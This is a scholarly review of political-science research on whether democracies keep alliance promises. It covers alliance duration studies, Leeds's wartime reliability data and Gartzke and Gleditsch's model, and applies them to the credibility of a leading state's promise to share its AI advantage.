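Lipson's theory relies most on openness. Outsiders can read a democracy's newspapers, follow its budget and listen to its opposition, so its government cannot easily bluff or prepare a surprise attack. This weakens its bargaining position but makes its promises easier to believe. A foreign government can see before it signs whether the promise has support beyond the current leader, and afterwards it can watch for moves to break the agreement. Because it expects to have time to react, it may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, had already argued that domestic politics affects how well other countries can monitor whether a state keeps its agreements.

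Openness helps only with promises that governments make in public, so it did nothing for the Hyde Park note. A warning is also of little use to a state that cannot act on it. An ally that expects to be abandoned can rearm or look for another protector, but a country years behind in AI might know in advance that the leader will break its promise and still have no way to catch up.

Voters must also know about a promise before they can punish a leader for breaking it, so audience costs depend on openness. Gaubatz and Lipson both rely on such punishment in their arguments. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, accept that democracies are reliable but call audience costs a "feeble explanation" for it. They point out that some autocrats also answer to an audience, such as the leadership of a ruling party. They cite Clare, who argues that the public punishes a broken alliance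 promise only when it considers the ally strategically important, and experiments by Levendusky and Horowitz in which leaders escaped most of the blame by saying that new information had changed their minds.

Harrison notes that Snyder and Borghard (2011) and Trachtenberg (2012) have questioned whether audience costs matter at all. Much of that criticism concerns threats made in a crisis, but it also applies fairly well to defence pacts, since backing out of either may spare voters a war. It applies less well to a promise to share medicines or computing power, which a government can keep without sending anyone to fight. Voters might still resent the expense, particularly if a rival benefits.

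### Vetoes, courts and respect for law

Cowhey argued that a leader who cannot change policy alone also cannot break a promise alone, and he used this to explain why some great powers can sustain international arrangements such as NATO and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. He reasoned that few countries will give such an arrangement more than token support unless they trust the great powers to stand by it, and that domestic constraints can make a government keep its word even when nothing abroad compels it to. According to Harrison, Cowhey looked at three features of the United States and Japan: the electoral system, the division of powers and the openness of politics.

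Dividing power might help a democracy keep its agreements. Suppose a president and two legislative chambers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of wanting to end an agreement. If any one of them can end it, the chance of losing it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. In practice their decisions are rarely independent, and when one party controls all three, the protection may almost disappear.

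Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) supports the argument with case studies of the United States and the European Union. Harrison reports that Martin found governments carried out their international commitments better where legislatures had a stronger, more settled role and put tighter limits on the executive. Harrison objects that both cases are unusual, since the United States is the world's dominant power and the European Union's member states had not finished integrating.

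Divided power protects whatever is already in place, so it helps only once a promise has become law. In June 1919 President Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, signed treaties promising to defend France against a German attack. In return, France dropped its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany. The American Senate never voted on Wilson's treaty, and the British one lapsed because it depended on American ratification. France had given up its demand without getting the promised protection. Promises that need new money or permission every year are also vulnerable, because a minority in the legislature can block them without ever voting to break them.

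A treaty that was hard to approve can still be easy to leave. The American Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, but does not specify who may end one. In December 1978 President Carter gave notice that the United States would leave its defence treaty with Taiwan, as the treaty allowed. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 on his own authority, thirty years after the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. A law of December 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO, but not other alliances, without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress.

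Of Gaubatz's reasons, respect for law depends least on institutions. DiGiuseppe and Poast describe it as the idea that democratic peoples value law in itself. Harrison connects it with Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett's broader claim that states try to follow the same norms abroad as at home. In a democracy, people expect contracts to bind, and the losers of an election accept defeat because they can try again next time. Governments used to settling disputes by compromise may therefore expect the same of one another.

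Citizens keep their contracts partly because courts enforce them, but states, like the gunslingers in Fearon's example, have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. Domestic law can even require a government to break a promise to another country, as the Atomic Energy Act did in 1946. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty.

### How long democratic alliances last

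Gaubatz tested the claim that democracies keep their commitments by comparing how long military alliances lasted among democracies, among non-democracies, and between the two. By democracies he meant liberal democracies, where majorities govern within limits set by a constitution. He took his alliances from the Correlates of War lists, the standard source before ATOP.

Studies of this kind usually estimate a hazard, the chance that an alliance ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the hazard is a constant 10 per cent, the share of alliances still in force after t years is 0.9ᵗ, and half are gone within seven years. If it is 5 per cent, half are still in force after thirteen. Survival analysis also includes alliances that were still in force when the data ended, recording only that each had lasted at least that long. Omitting them would remove the longest-lived cases, and treating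 them as finished would understate how long they lasted.

Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies had lasted longer than alliances between non-democracies or mixed alliances of the two. Having only one democracy brought no comparable advantage. This matters for the theory because most of the reasons above concern what happens inside one state, so they should apply whether or not its partner is a democracy. For example, a president who needs Congress's permission to break a treaty needs it in either case.

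Gaubatz's results show an advantage only where both partners are democracies, so they support the dyadic claim and not the monadic one. If democracies were more reliable towards everyone, mixed alliances would outlast those between non-democracies. Suppose a democracy has a 2 per cent chance of ending an alliance in any year, another state has a 6 per cent chance, and either partner can end it alone. The yearly chance of the alliance ending is then about 4 per cent for two democracies, 8 per cent for a mixed pair and 12 per cent for two non-democracies. Half of the alliances would be over after about 17, 8 and 6 years respectively.

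Common interests between democracies might produce this pattern even if neither partner is especially trustworthy. Mousseau (2003), whose work Harrison reviews, found that democracies with market economies voted alike in the United Nations General Assembly between 1950 and 1991. States that want the same things have less reason to leave an alliance. After 1945 most democracies also had the same enemy, and many belonged to NATO. A researcher who splits alliances into pairs turns NATO's twelve founders into 66 cases, 55 of them pairs of democracies (Portugal was then a dictatorship). All 66 began on the same day and have survived for largely the same reasons, so they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to 66.

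The causation could also run the other way. Jaeger notes that some scholars think peace produces democracy, and DiGiuseppe and Poast cite Gibler and Wolford's argument that alliances produce it by removing threats to their members. Portugal fits that account reasonably well, since it joined NATO in 1949 and became a democracy only in the 1970s. If the account is right, peaceful regions may produce both long alliances and democratic governments.

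### Reed and Bennett check the result

William Reed retested Gaubatz's finding in *Alliance Duration and Democracy* (1997) and also found that alliances between democracies lasted longer. This makes it less likely that the result came from one researcher's choices about method. Reed's study could not settle what caused the pattern, because both studies drew on much the same history, in which long alliances between democracies were concentrated in the Western bloc after 1945.

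D. Scott Bennett set democracy against rival explanations in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997). He applied a hazard model to 207 alliances and let the characteristics of each one change from year to year, so that a member which became a democracy in mid-alliance counted as one only from then on. He compared four accounts of why alliances last:

- States form alliances to add to their military strength, and leave when threats or their own power change.
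- A strong state protects a weak one in return for influence over its policy, and the bargain holds while both still want it.
- Domestic politics decides, including the type of regime and changes of regime.
- Alliances become institutions, with staffs and habits that make them harder to end as they age.

Bennett found support for key parts of both the domestic account and the bargain between strong and weak states. The evidence on military strength was poor, and one of the variables for it had a significant effect opposite to the one predicted. His results on democracy itself were mixed, depending on which measure of democracy he used.

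This sensitivity is unsurprising for a period that begins in 1816, because there were so few democracies in the nineteenth century that reclassifying one great power can change the result. The Polity data put Britain below the usual threshold of 6 until 1880, while Michael Doyle's much-used list of liberal states counts it from 1832. Whether Britain's alliances in the Crimean War and half a century of its alliance with Portugal count as a democracy's commitments therefore depends on which source a researcher uses.

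Bennett also found that alliances became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted. This is striking because weak alliances tend to dissolve first, which lowers the average risk among those that remain. If fifty strong alliances each have a 2 per cent chance of dissolving in any year and fifty weak ones have a 20 per cent chance, the average is 11 per cent at the start. After ten years, about 41 strong alliances and 5 weak ones survive, and the average has fallen to about 4 per cent, although no alliance has grown stronger. Bennett's alliances became more fragile with age despite this effect, so a promise about AI that has lasted ten years may deserve no extra trust because of its age.

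### Lipson's contracting advantage

Lipson began from a different puzzle, which was why democracies often go to war but almost never with each other. Building on Fearon's account of the commitment problem, he concluded that constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage", meaning that their open politics, accountable leaders and settled constitutions let them make lasting agreements with one another.

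In Fearon's example, once A's new weapons arrive, keeping its promise to B means giving up 40. If voters, legislators and courts can impose a penalty equivalent to 25 on A's government for breaking the promise, the government will still break it. But it would keep a promise to leave B 20, which it would have no reason to do if nobody could punish it. Democratic institutions thus make moderate promises believable, but not very large ones. How much they can help with a promise to share AI depends on how much the leader would have to give up.

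Lipson tested his theory against two centuries of relations between democracies. The settlement of the Alabama claims shows the kind of bargain the theory predicts. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other raiders for the Confederacy, and the United States demanded compensation for the ships the raiders sank. The two governments agreed to arbitration in 1871, the tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million the next year, and Britain paid. The two countries' 1817 agreement to limit their warships on the Great Lakes is still in force, but it supports the theory less well because Britain was not a democracy by any usual standard when the agreement was made.

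Christopher Layne had already challenged this reading of history in *Kant or Cant* (1994). He studied four crises in which democracies came close to war, including the confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898. France withdrew, and Layne attributed this to its military weakness rather than trust between democracies. The two countries settled their colonial disputes in a lasting agreement six years later, as Lipson would expect. But by then both were worried about Germany, so either the contracting advantage or the shared threat could explain the agreement.

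In Lipson's theory, the contracting advantage belongs to pairs of constitutional democracies, so it does not cover a democracy's agreements with an autocratic rival. Those agreements are less secure because the democracy cannot see into the autocrat's politics and has little reason to think that anyone at home could stop him from breaking his word. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, followed roughly this course. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed all 2,692 missiles it banned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having secretly developed a forbidden missile, and it left the treaty in 2019. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the opposite case, because the democracy was the one that abandoned it, and it withdrew openly with six months' notice.

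Openness, legislative vetoes and constitutional rules do not depend on who a democracy's partner is, so even an autocratic rival might find its promises believable. Audience costs do depend on the partner, since voters may forgive a breach against an adversary. The rival's own trustworthiness would not matter if the leader in AI simply owed it a payment, but the leader would probably want something in return for sharing, such as limits on the rival's own AI programme, and would then have to trust the rival to comply. The Baruch Plan failed over a similar exchange of inspections for disarmament. Lipson's theory therefore offers Japan or Britain considerably more reassurance than it offers China, and Gaubatz's finding that alliances between democracies and non-democracies had no special durability is consistent with that.

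### From lasting longer to being honoured

Gaubatz, Reed and Bennett all measured how long alliances lasted, but alliances can end for many reasons besides a broken promise. Their purpose may disappear, or the members may replace them with a new treaty. Harrison cites research by Leeds and Savun, which found that only about a third of alliances ended because a member opportunistically broke the agreement.

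Democratic alliances could therefore last longer even if democracies were no more honest than other states. Suppose that 3 per cent of all alliances end in a breach each year, and that a further 5 per cent of alliances between democracies and 9 per cent of other alliances end for innocent reasons. Half of the democratic alliances would then be over in about eight years, compared with five and a half for the others. But if judged by how their alliances ended, democracies would look worse, because three in eight of their alliances would eventually end in a breach, compared with one in four of the others.

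Britain and Portugal trace their alliance to the fourteenth century, and in a treaty of 1661 England promised to defend Portugal's colonies against all enemies. When India invaded the Portuguese colony of Goa in December 1961, Portugal appealed to Britain under the old treaties. Britain refused to fight India, a fellow member of the Commonwealth, but the alliance continued. The French Republic's alliance with tsarist Russia was much shorter, but the allies did better in its main test. DiGiuseppe and Poast quote Théophile Delcassé, later France's foreign minister, arguing for it in 1887 because the two countries faced the same enemies. Both went to war in 1914 as the allies had intended, and the alliance collapsed only after the revolutions of 1917, when Russia's new Bolshevik government left the war.

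Partners of democracies do behave as if they expected help. DiGiuseppe and Poast found that between 1950 and 2001, states with a democratic partner in a defence pact spent less on their own forces, while states whose partners were not democracies showed no such pattern. The result held when they accounted for the way a state's decisions about arms and allies influence each other. This is good evidence that governments believed democratic promises. But the study covers the Cold War and its aftermath, when the democratic ally was often the United States, with troops stationed nearby. Belief in those promises may have owed more to American power and soldiers than to American institutions.

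Long-lasting alliances may even be a sign of unreliability. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, suggest that democracies maintain formal alliances because their informal promises are so weak. A good record of compliance would not prove that democracies are reliable either, since Chiba and colleagues show that democracies are careful to promise less.

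Harrison tried to test reliability more directly with data for 1816 to 1991. He counted an alliance as abrogated only if a member invoked it and its partner then failed to do what the treaty required. With this stricter definition, he found little evidence that democracy made a difference. That is weak evidence that no difference exists, because the study was a master's thesis and allies rarely refuse a call for help. But unlike the duration studies, it tested whether allies did what they had promised. In 2003, the year *Reliable Partners* appeared, Brett Ashley Leeds published a larger test of the same kind and found that democracies in her data broke fewer promises.

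## 2000–2003: Leeds counts which alliance promises were kept in war

In 1980, researchers first counted how often allies fight for one another, and found that they usually did not. Alan Ned Sabrosky, writing in a volume from the Correlates of War project, examined whether allies joined alliance members that had gone to war. According to Storm, they did so in only 27 per cent of cases. Randolph Siverson and Joel King found a figure of 23 per cent in a study of alliances and war between 1815 and 1965, published the same year.

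If those figures were right, it is hard to see why governments formed alliances. An alliance takes time to negotiate, requires spending and limits its members' freedom of action, and a partner that fails to help three times out of four is worth little. Leeds and her colleagues started from this puzzle, since existing theories of why leaders form alliances made little sense if allies rarely helped. They suspected that the figures came from faulty measurement, because many treaties cover only a particular enemy or region, and many do not require anyone to fight.

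### Reading the treaties

Leeds and her colleagues read the text of each treaty and noted what the ally had promised, whereas Sabrosky had asked whether the ally fought. They compared the promise with what the ally did only if the casus foederis, the event that triggers the obligation, had occurred.

The Russo-Japanese War shows how much this matters. Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904. Britain was allied with Japan, and France and China were each allied with Russia. None of the three fought, so a count of who joined the war gives a reliability of zero out of three.

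Neither Britain nor France broke its treaty by staying out of the Russo-Japanese War. Under the Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902, if either country was at war with a single power, the other had to stay strictly neutral and try to keep third countries out. It had to fight only if another power joined the enemy. No other power joined Russia, so Britain kept its promise by staying neutral. France had promised to help Russia against an attack by Germany, or by one of Germany's allies with German support. Japan was not allied with Germany, so France had no duty to fight.

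China had broken its promise, at least on paper. In a secret treaty of 1896, it and Russia had agreed to support each other with all available forces if Japan attacked China, Korea or Russian territory in East Asia. When Japan did so, China declared itself neutral within days. It had a fair excuse, since Russian troops had occupied Manchuria in 1900 and had not left when they were supposed to. Someone coding the case has to decide whether Russia's conduct had already released China from the treaty. If it had not, the three allies kept one of the two promises that came due, and the third never came due.

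An invented example shows how the same correction can raise a rate of 25 per cent to about 75. Suppose that in 100 cases a state goes to war while it has an ally, and the ally fights beside it in 25. In 53 of the cases the war fell outside the treaty's terms, though the ally fought anyway in 4. In another 30 the treaty required the ally to fight, and it did so in 21. In the last 17 the treaty required only restraint, and the ally complied in 14. Allies therefore kept 35 of the 47 promises that applied, or 74.5 per cent, although their behaviour is the same in both calculations.

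Leeds and her colleagues reached that figure using real treaties and wars from 1816 to 1944. Theirs is the better measure of whether states keep their word, but the older one is still useful. A Russian general planning for war with Japan needed to know whether any ally would join the fighting, and none did. A government offered a share of an AI lead should likewise ask how much the agreement obliges the leader to do, since a state can have a perfect record of keeping promises that require very little.

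### Promises to hold back

Promises to rivals are more often promises of restraint, such as neutrality or non-aggression, than promises of help. By Storm's account, 74.5 per cent is a combined rate for promises of defence, offence and non-aggression. In the invented example, allies kept 70 per cent of promises to fight and 82 per cent of promises to hold back. Real allies probably also kept promises to hold back more often. Storm reports that researchers who extended the data to 2003 found a rate of 50 per cent for all alliances but only 41 per cent for those with defence obligations, so the rate for the other alliances must have been above 50 per cent.

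This is unsurprising, because most governments want to stay out of other countries' wars. Britain, for example, did not want to fight Russia in 1904. Restraint is harder when a state stands to gain from attacking. Between 1934 and 1939 Germany signed non-aggression agreements with Poland, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia and the Soviet Union, and by the end of 1941 it had sent its army into all five. The Soviet Union signed such pacts with Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Poland in 1932, and by the summer of 1940 it had attacked or annexed all four.

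The neutrality pact that the Soviet Union and Japan signed in April 1941 lasted longer. Ten weeks later Germany, Japan's ally, invaded the Soviet Union, and Japan stayed out. The Soviets stayed out of Japan's war with the United States until August 1945. Then, with Germany beaten and about eight months of the pact left, they attacked the Japanese army in Manchuria. Each side had kept its promise while a second front would have been ruinous. A study that stops in 1944 includes the years when the pact held but not the breach.

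The same ally can also keep a treaty one year and break it the next. Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary. In August 1914 it declared itself neutral, arguing that Austria had started the war by attacking Serbia and that the alliance was defensive. A count of which allies fought would class Italy as unreliable in 1914, although its reading of the treaty was sound. But the treaty also forbade members to join an alliance against one another. Italy broke that term in April 1915, when it secretly agreed to join Britain, France and Russia in return for Austrian territory. It declared war on Austria the next month.

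In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek expect allies to stay at peace with one another longer when their treaty contains a non-aggression promise or a procedure for settling disputes, and when it sets up a permanent organization or joint military institutions. If they are right, a rival should prefer a sharing commitment run by a standing body to a bare pledge. But a standing body does not guarantee sharing, since the Combined Policy Committee was still meeting in 1946 when Truman refused to give Britain the designs it wanted.

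### Why leaders break promises they chose to make

Once it was clear that allies kept about three promises in four, researchers had to explain the fourth. Theory had predicted that violations would be very rare. Long, in *A Winning Proposition?*, describes three models that lead to this conclusion:

- James Morrow (1994) reasons that alliances are costly even in peacetime, so only states with real interests in common will pay for them.
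- Fearon, in a paper of 1997, treats an alliance as a way for leaders to tie their own hands. Because breaking it would be costly, a leader who does not mean to fight has no reason to sign.
- Alastair Smith (1995) argues that states form only alliances that benefit them, so nearly all should be reliable. Violations look common because aggressors pick out the unreliable few.

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds accepted that leaders mostly sign agreements they expect to keep, but identified two conditions under which they might still break them. A leader who would suffer little from breaking a promise may be tempted to sign it and hope never to have to keep it. Something important may also change after the signing.

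An example with invented numbers shows how leaders who lose little by breaking promises can end up making promises they won't keep. Suppose an alliance is worth 10 to a leader because it deters attackers, but there is still a one in five chance that someone attacks the ally. The leader would lose 60 by defending the ally. If the leader would lose 80 by breaking the promise, the leader would fight, so the expected loss from signing is 60 × 0.2 = 12. That is more than the alliance is worth, so the leader does not sign. If the leader would lose only 30 by breaking the promise, the leader would abandon the ally, so the expected loss is 30 × 0.2 = 6 and the leader signs.

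Now suppose fighting would mean a loss of 40 and breaking the promise a loss of 50. This leader would fight, expects to lose 40 × 0.2 = 8, and signs in good faith. Ten years later the enemy has rearmed, and fighting would mean a loss of 90. If the attack comes then, the leader breaks a promise made in good faith.

Leeds expected democracies to break fewer promises because their leaders face greater consequences for doing so. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, summarize her reasoning that elections give voters regular opportunities to punish a leader. The threat of punishment would work partly by stopping leaders from signing promises they did not mean to keep. A foreign government benefits from that caution only if it gets a promise.

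Leeds expected major powers to break more promises, because weaker states can do less to punish them. She also pointed out that aggressors can see many of the changes that weaken an alliance, and may attack for that reason. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, a later article, supports this, finding that states are especially likely to start disputes with members of unreliable alliances. These disputes are also the least likely to escalate, as a target that expects no help has good reason to give way.

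### What predicted a violation

Leeds tested her argument on 143 cases between 1816 and 1944 in which a state had to keep or break a wartime promise to an ally. States kept their promises in about 75 per cent of these cases and broke them in the other 36 or so. She used a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic of a state or its circumstances changed the odds of a violation, holding the others constant.

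The results matched all four of Leeds's predictions. Non-democracies broke their promises more often than democracies, and major powers more often than minor ones. Violations were also more likely if a state's power or policymaking institutions had changed since it signed the treaty. Leeds calls both kinds of change powerful predictors of violation.

Kimball and Alatassi report that major powers tended to break their promises to minor powers. Minor powers tended to keep their promises to major powers, and promises between states of similar rank usually held. A country far ahead in AI would be making promises to weaker states, the kind of promise that was broken most often.

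The United States is both a democracy and a major power, so these findings have opposite implications for its reliability. Suppose a nondemocratic minor power breaks its word 25 times in 100, which is odds of one to three. If being a democracy halves those odds and being a major power doubles them, a democratic major power will also break its word 25 times in 100. Even if democracies are more reliable than comparable states, the most powerful democracy may be no more reliable than an average state.

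*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* reports that in Leeds's analysis, changes in a state's power, whether losses or gains, were among the strongest predictors of wartime violations. A state that has lost power may be unable to help its allies. In March 1940 France and Britain promised not to make peace with Germany separately, but in June, with its army beaten, France asked for an armistice. A state that has grown stronger needs its partners less and can take by force what it once had to bargain for. When Hitler signed the agreement with Poland in 1934, Germany was only beginning to rearm. By September 1939 it could defeat Poland in about five weeks. Hitler both signed the agreement and broke it, so a change of government cannot explain the breach.

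This is the most worrying of Leeds's results for a promise to share an AI lead, because the promise would matter only if the leader's power had grown enormously since it was made. None of her cases involved that kind of gain. Scholars usually measure national power with the Correlates of War project's index, which combines total and urban population, military personnel and spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. A lead in AI would barely affect such an index until it had transformed the country's economy or army. The historical record suggests that a gain in power makes a country more likely to break its alliance promises, but we cannot infer from it how much a very large and sudden gain would raise that likelihood.

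A revolution or coup changes how a country makes policy, and the new rulers may feel no duty to keep the old ones' promises, as the Bolsheviks showed in 1917. An ordinary election changes the leader but not the institutions, so Leeds's result on institutional change is no evidence that alliances are in danger whenever an opposition party wins. If anything, it favours established democracies, which have revolutions and coups less often than other states.

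The change that matters may also happen to the partner, which may have looked formidable when the treaty was signed but lost a war since. Leeds observed that a weak state would be especially reluctant to join a losing side. Long argues that all potential allies share this reluctance, and that governments judge their chances of winning partly by how the partner fared in earlier wars.

Change since signing could also explain Bennett's finding that alliances become more fragile with age. Members of an old alliance have had more time for their power and institutions to change, so their treaty is more likely to reflect a bargain that no longer suits them. Partners in a sharing commitment might avoid this problem by renegotiating it regularly, but each renegotiation would give a leader whose power had grown a chance to offer less.

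### The limits of evidence that ends in 1944

Leeds's data stop in 1944 because only the first phase of the ATOP dataset, covering 1815 to 1944, was complete when she and three co-authors introduced it in 2002. Her study therefore leaves out NATO, the Cold War and nuclear weapons, along with most of the alliances that democracies have made.

Leeds's data also contain very little evidence about the United States. After ending its alliance with France in 1800, the country made hardly any military commitments until 1942. Even in the First World War it fought as an "associated power" because President Wilson did not want to call it an ally. The democratic record before 1945 comes largely from Britain and France, much of it from the two world wars. Germany threatened their own security in both wars, so they might well have fought without any treaty.

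With only about 36 violations, a few debatable cases could change the results. If 40 of the 143 cases involved democracies, and democracies broke their word in 5 of them, their violation rate would be 12.5 per cent, against 30 per cent for the other states (31 of 103). If a coder then reclassified three of the other states' violations as democratic ones, the rates would be 19 and 28 per cent, and the gap would shrink by about half. The cases are also not independent, because a single large war can supply many of them.

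Counting promises only in war also misses some of the most important failures. In 1925 France promised to help Czechoslovakia if Germany attacked it. When Hitler threatened to attack in September 1938, France and Britain pressed the Czechoslovaks to give up their border regions, then agreed to the transfer at Munich. Czechoslovakia gave in without fighting, so there was no war in which France could break its promise. In September 1939 France declared war on Germany two days after the invasion of Poland, which counts as keeping its word. But in May the French high command had told the Poles to expect a major offensive about two weeks after France mobilized. The French army made only a small advance into the Saar and then withdrew, while Poland collapsed.

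These omissions are not unusual. Kimball and Alatassi counted 66 alliances that a member had violated in the period they studied, and only 15 of the violations took place during a war. A study of wartime promises like Leeds's would leave out the other 51. Most ways of breaking a promise to share an AI lead would resemble these peacetime violations, since the leader could delay, share less than it had promised or withdraw without a crisis forcing it to act.

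Later datasets, which include the decades after 1944, give lower estimates of reliability. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, for example, finds that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked in wars across two hundred years. Leeds found that democracies were more reliable allies, but Gartzke and Gleditsch concluded in 2004 that they were less likely than other states to fight for their allies.

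## 2004: Gartzke and Gleditsch find democracies less likely to fight for their allies

Gaubatz had found that alliances between democracies last longer than others. Gartzke and Gleditsch thought this might be a sign that democracies are unreliable, though most scholars took it as a sign that they keep their word. In their account, a treaty makes a promise believable because the signatories give up some freedom of action, spend money on planning together and stake their reputations on the result. A government that its friends already trust gains little from this, so less trusted governments will sign more treaties and stay in them longer.

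Suppose that without a treaty an autocracy would help a threatened friend 60 times in 100, and a democracy 30 times. A treaty raises the autocracy's figure to 70 and the democracy's to 60. If states sign only when a treaty adds more than 15 points, only the democracy signs. Anyone who counts treaties, or measures how long they last, will then rank the democracy first, even though with a treaty it is only as reliable as the autocracy is without one. Gartzke and Gleditsch call democracies "most improved" by formal commitments, but a large improvement can reflect a low starting point.

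The atomic promises to Britain fit this account well. Truman disregarded Roosevelt's private note, while every president since Eisenhower has kept the agreement that went through Congress. If this pattern holds generally, a government hoping for a share of an American AI lead should press for a treaty rather than rely on speeches and private assurances.

Other facts fit less well with the idea that democracies use treaties to make up for weak informal commitments. The United States has armed Israel for decades without a defence treaty, so a democracy's informal commitment can be very strong. Chiba and colleagues later showed that democracies also like treaties that promise only consultation. A state making up for weak informal commitments ought to prefer firm treaties, because a promise to consult adds little to its credibility.

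### Few people make the treaty, and many decide on the war

Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that a democracy's promises may be weak partly because following foreign policy takes effort. Organized interest groups make that effort and most voters do not, so a treaty may reflect what a minority wants, but everybody notices a war.

A hypothetical country of a hundred citizens is negotiating an alliance. Ten of them trade with the future ally and would each gain 4 from the treaty. The other ninety would each lose 3 if the ally were attacked and the country had to fight, which has a one in five chance of happening. Following the talks closely enough to influence them takes time and trouble equivalent to a loss of 2. The ten traders find this worthwhile, but the other ninety each expect to lose only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so they ignore the talks and the government signs. If the ally is then attacked and the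 country has to fight, each of the ninety stands to lose 3 for certain. Opposing the war is now worth an effort of 2, so the government faces ninety citizens against the war and ten in favour.

Chiba and colleagues accept the first half of this argument. They do not expect most people to know what a treaty says until a crisis makes its wording matter. But they think public attention can also help the ally, because the opposition can then accuse the leader of abandoning a friend and dishonouring the country. They add that the legislators who approve a treaty are ambitious and may one day have to carry it out, which gives them a reason to consider more than the traders' interests.

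British policy before 1914 went roughly as Gartzke and Gleditsch would predict, until just before Britain entered the war. A few ministers allowed British and French staff officers to begin planning together in 1906, and most of the cabinet learned of it only in 1911. When Germany declared war on France in August 1914, ministers were still divided over whether Britain owed France anything. The French ambassador, Paul Cambon, is said to have asked whether the English still had the word "honour" in their language. The German invasion of Belgium, which had little to do with the staff talks, persuaded most of the cabinet and the public to support going to war.

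A commitment to share an AI lead would probably attract the same uneven attention. AI companies and a few officials would follow the negotiations closely, while most taxpayers would notice only when the transfers began. But the companies would often lose from the promise, so they would have reason to weaken it during drafting.

### When an election replaces the promiser

Elections add a difficulty, because the person who has to keep a promise may not be the one who made it. Gartzke and Gleditsch study this with a formal model of three states, in which C may attack B and A must decide whether to help B.

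The states disagree about some policy, which can take any value on a scale. B wants 0, which is the policy now in force, and C wants 0.8. A's possible leaders are spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, so all of them are closer to B than to C, but some only just. A leader's loss is the gap between the policy that results and the one he or she wants, plus any costs. Events happen in this order:

1. A's leader decides whether to sign an alliance with B, which costs 0.05.
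2. In an autocracy the leader stays in office. In a democracy an election brings in a new leader, who may stand anywhere in the range.
3. C sees who is in office and decides whether to attack B.
4. If C attacks, A's leader fights or stays out. Staying out in breach of an alliance costs 0.1.

If C fights only B, it has a 0.5 chance of winning and imposing its policy. If A joins B, the chance falls to 0.25. Fighting lowers A's payoff by 0.2 and C's by 0.22. Against B alone, C's expected gain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than it loses by fighting, so it attacks. Against A and B together, its expected gain is only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so it doesn't attack.

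If a leader of A wants a policy of 0.1 and A stays out of the war, the leader has an even chance of losing 0.1 or 0.7, an average loss of 0.4. If A fights, the average falls to 0.25, but fighting itself adds a loss of 0.2, for a total of 0.45, so without a treaty this leader stays out. With a treaty, staying out adds a loss of 0.1, for a total of 0.5, so the leader fights. The same calculation for other positions shows that no leader gains by fighting without a treaty, and that a treaty makes leaders fight if they want a policy below 0.2.

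In the autocracy, a leader below 0.2 signs. C can see that the promise is good and does not attack, so the leader loses at most 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 instead of 0.4. A leader above 0.2 does not sign, because C would attack anyway and the leader would lose from both the treaty and the breach for no gain. Since 0.2 is 60 per cent of 1/3, 60 leaders in 100 sign, and all of them would keep their word.

In the democracy, the leader who signs must guess who comes next. With a probability of 0.6 the successor is below 0.2 and C holds back. With a probability of 0.4 the successor is above 0.2, C attacks, and A abandons B, at a loss of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Assume that the old leader still cares about all this after leaving office. If he or she wants a policy of x, signing brings an expected loss of

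0.05 + 0.6x + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.6x.

Not signing brings a loss of 0.4, so every leader below 0.25 signs. That is 75 in 100 democratic leaders, and 30 of their 75 promises (40 per cent) fail. The democracies sign more alliances than the autocracies (75 against 60) but have fewer that work (45 against 60). Leaders between 0.2 and 0.25 sign promises that they would break themselves, in the hope that their successors will be better friends to B. Some of the inequalities printed in the article appear to use 1/3 where a probability of 1 belongs, so comparing the expected losses directly is a safer way to check the result.

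The result depends heavily on how different the successor is. Gaubatz argued that democratic successions are orderly and mild. Suppose there is an even chance that the leader either wins re-election or is succeeded by someone with the same views. Then the promise of a leader below 0.2 holds with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the failures halve to 20 per cent. Leaders above 0.2 no longer sign, so the democracies no longer have the larger number of treaties.

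It depends even more on the penalty for breaking a promise, which is 0.1 here for both kinds of state. Leeds and Lipson think that democratic leaders face a larger one. If the penalty in the democracy were 0.17, a leader would keep the promise as long as their preferred policy was at least 0.34. Every leader in the range is closer to B than that, so all the promises would hold, however often the voters changed the government. The theoretical dispute is therefore about whether elections do more to raise the penalty or to bring in leaders who want to break promises, and the model cannot settle that.

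Nobody has a record from which to estimate these numbers for AI. A foreign government could at least ask how far apart the main American parties are on sharing, since an election is much less likely to undo a promise that both favour.

### Czechoslovakia, 1938–1939

Gartzke and Gleditsch use Czechoslovakia as their example of democracies failing an ally. Nieman and Gibler, writing in 2023 about the fears of NATO's eastern members, use the same example and point out that shared democratic institutions did not stop France from abandoning its ally. Because Czechoslovakia was a democracy, the case counts against the claim that democracies are reliable allies to each other, as well as the claim that they are reliable allies in general.

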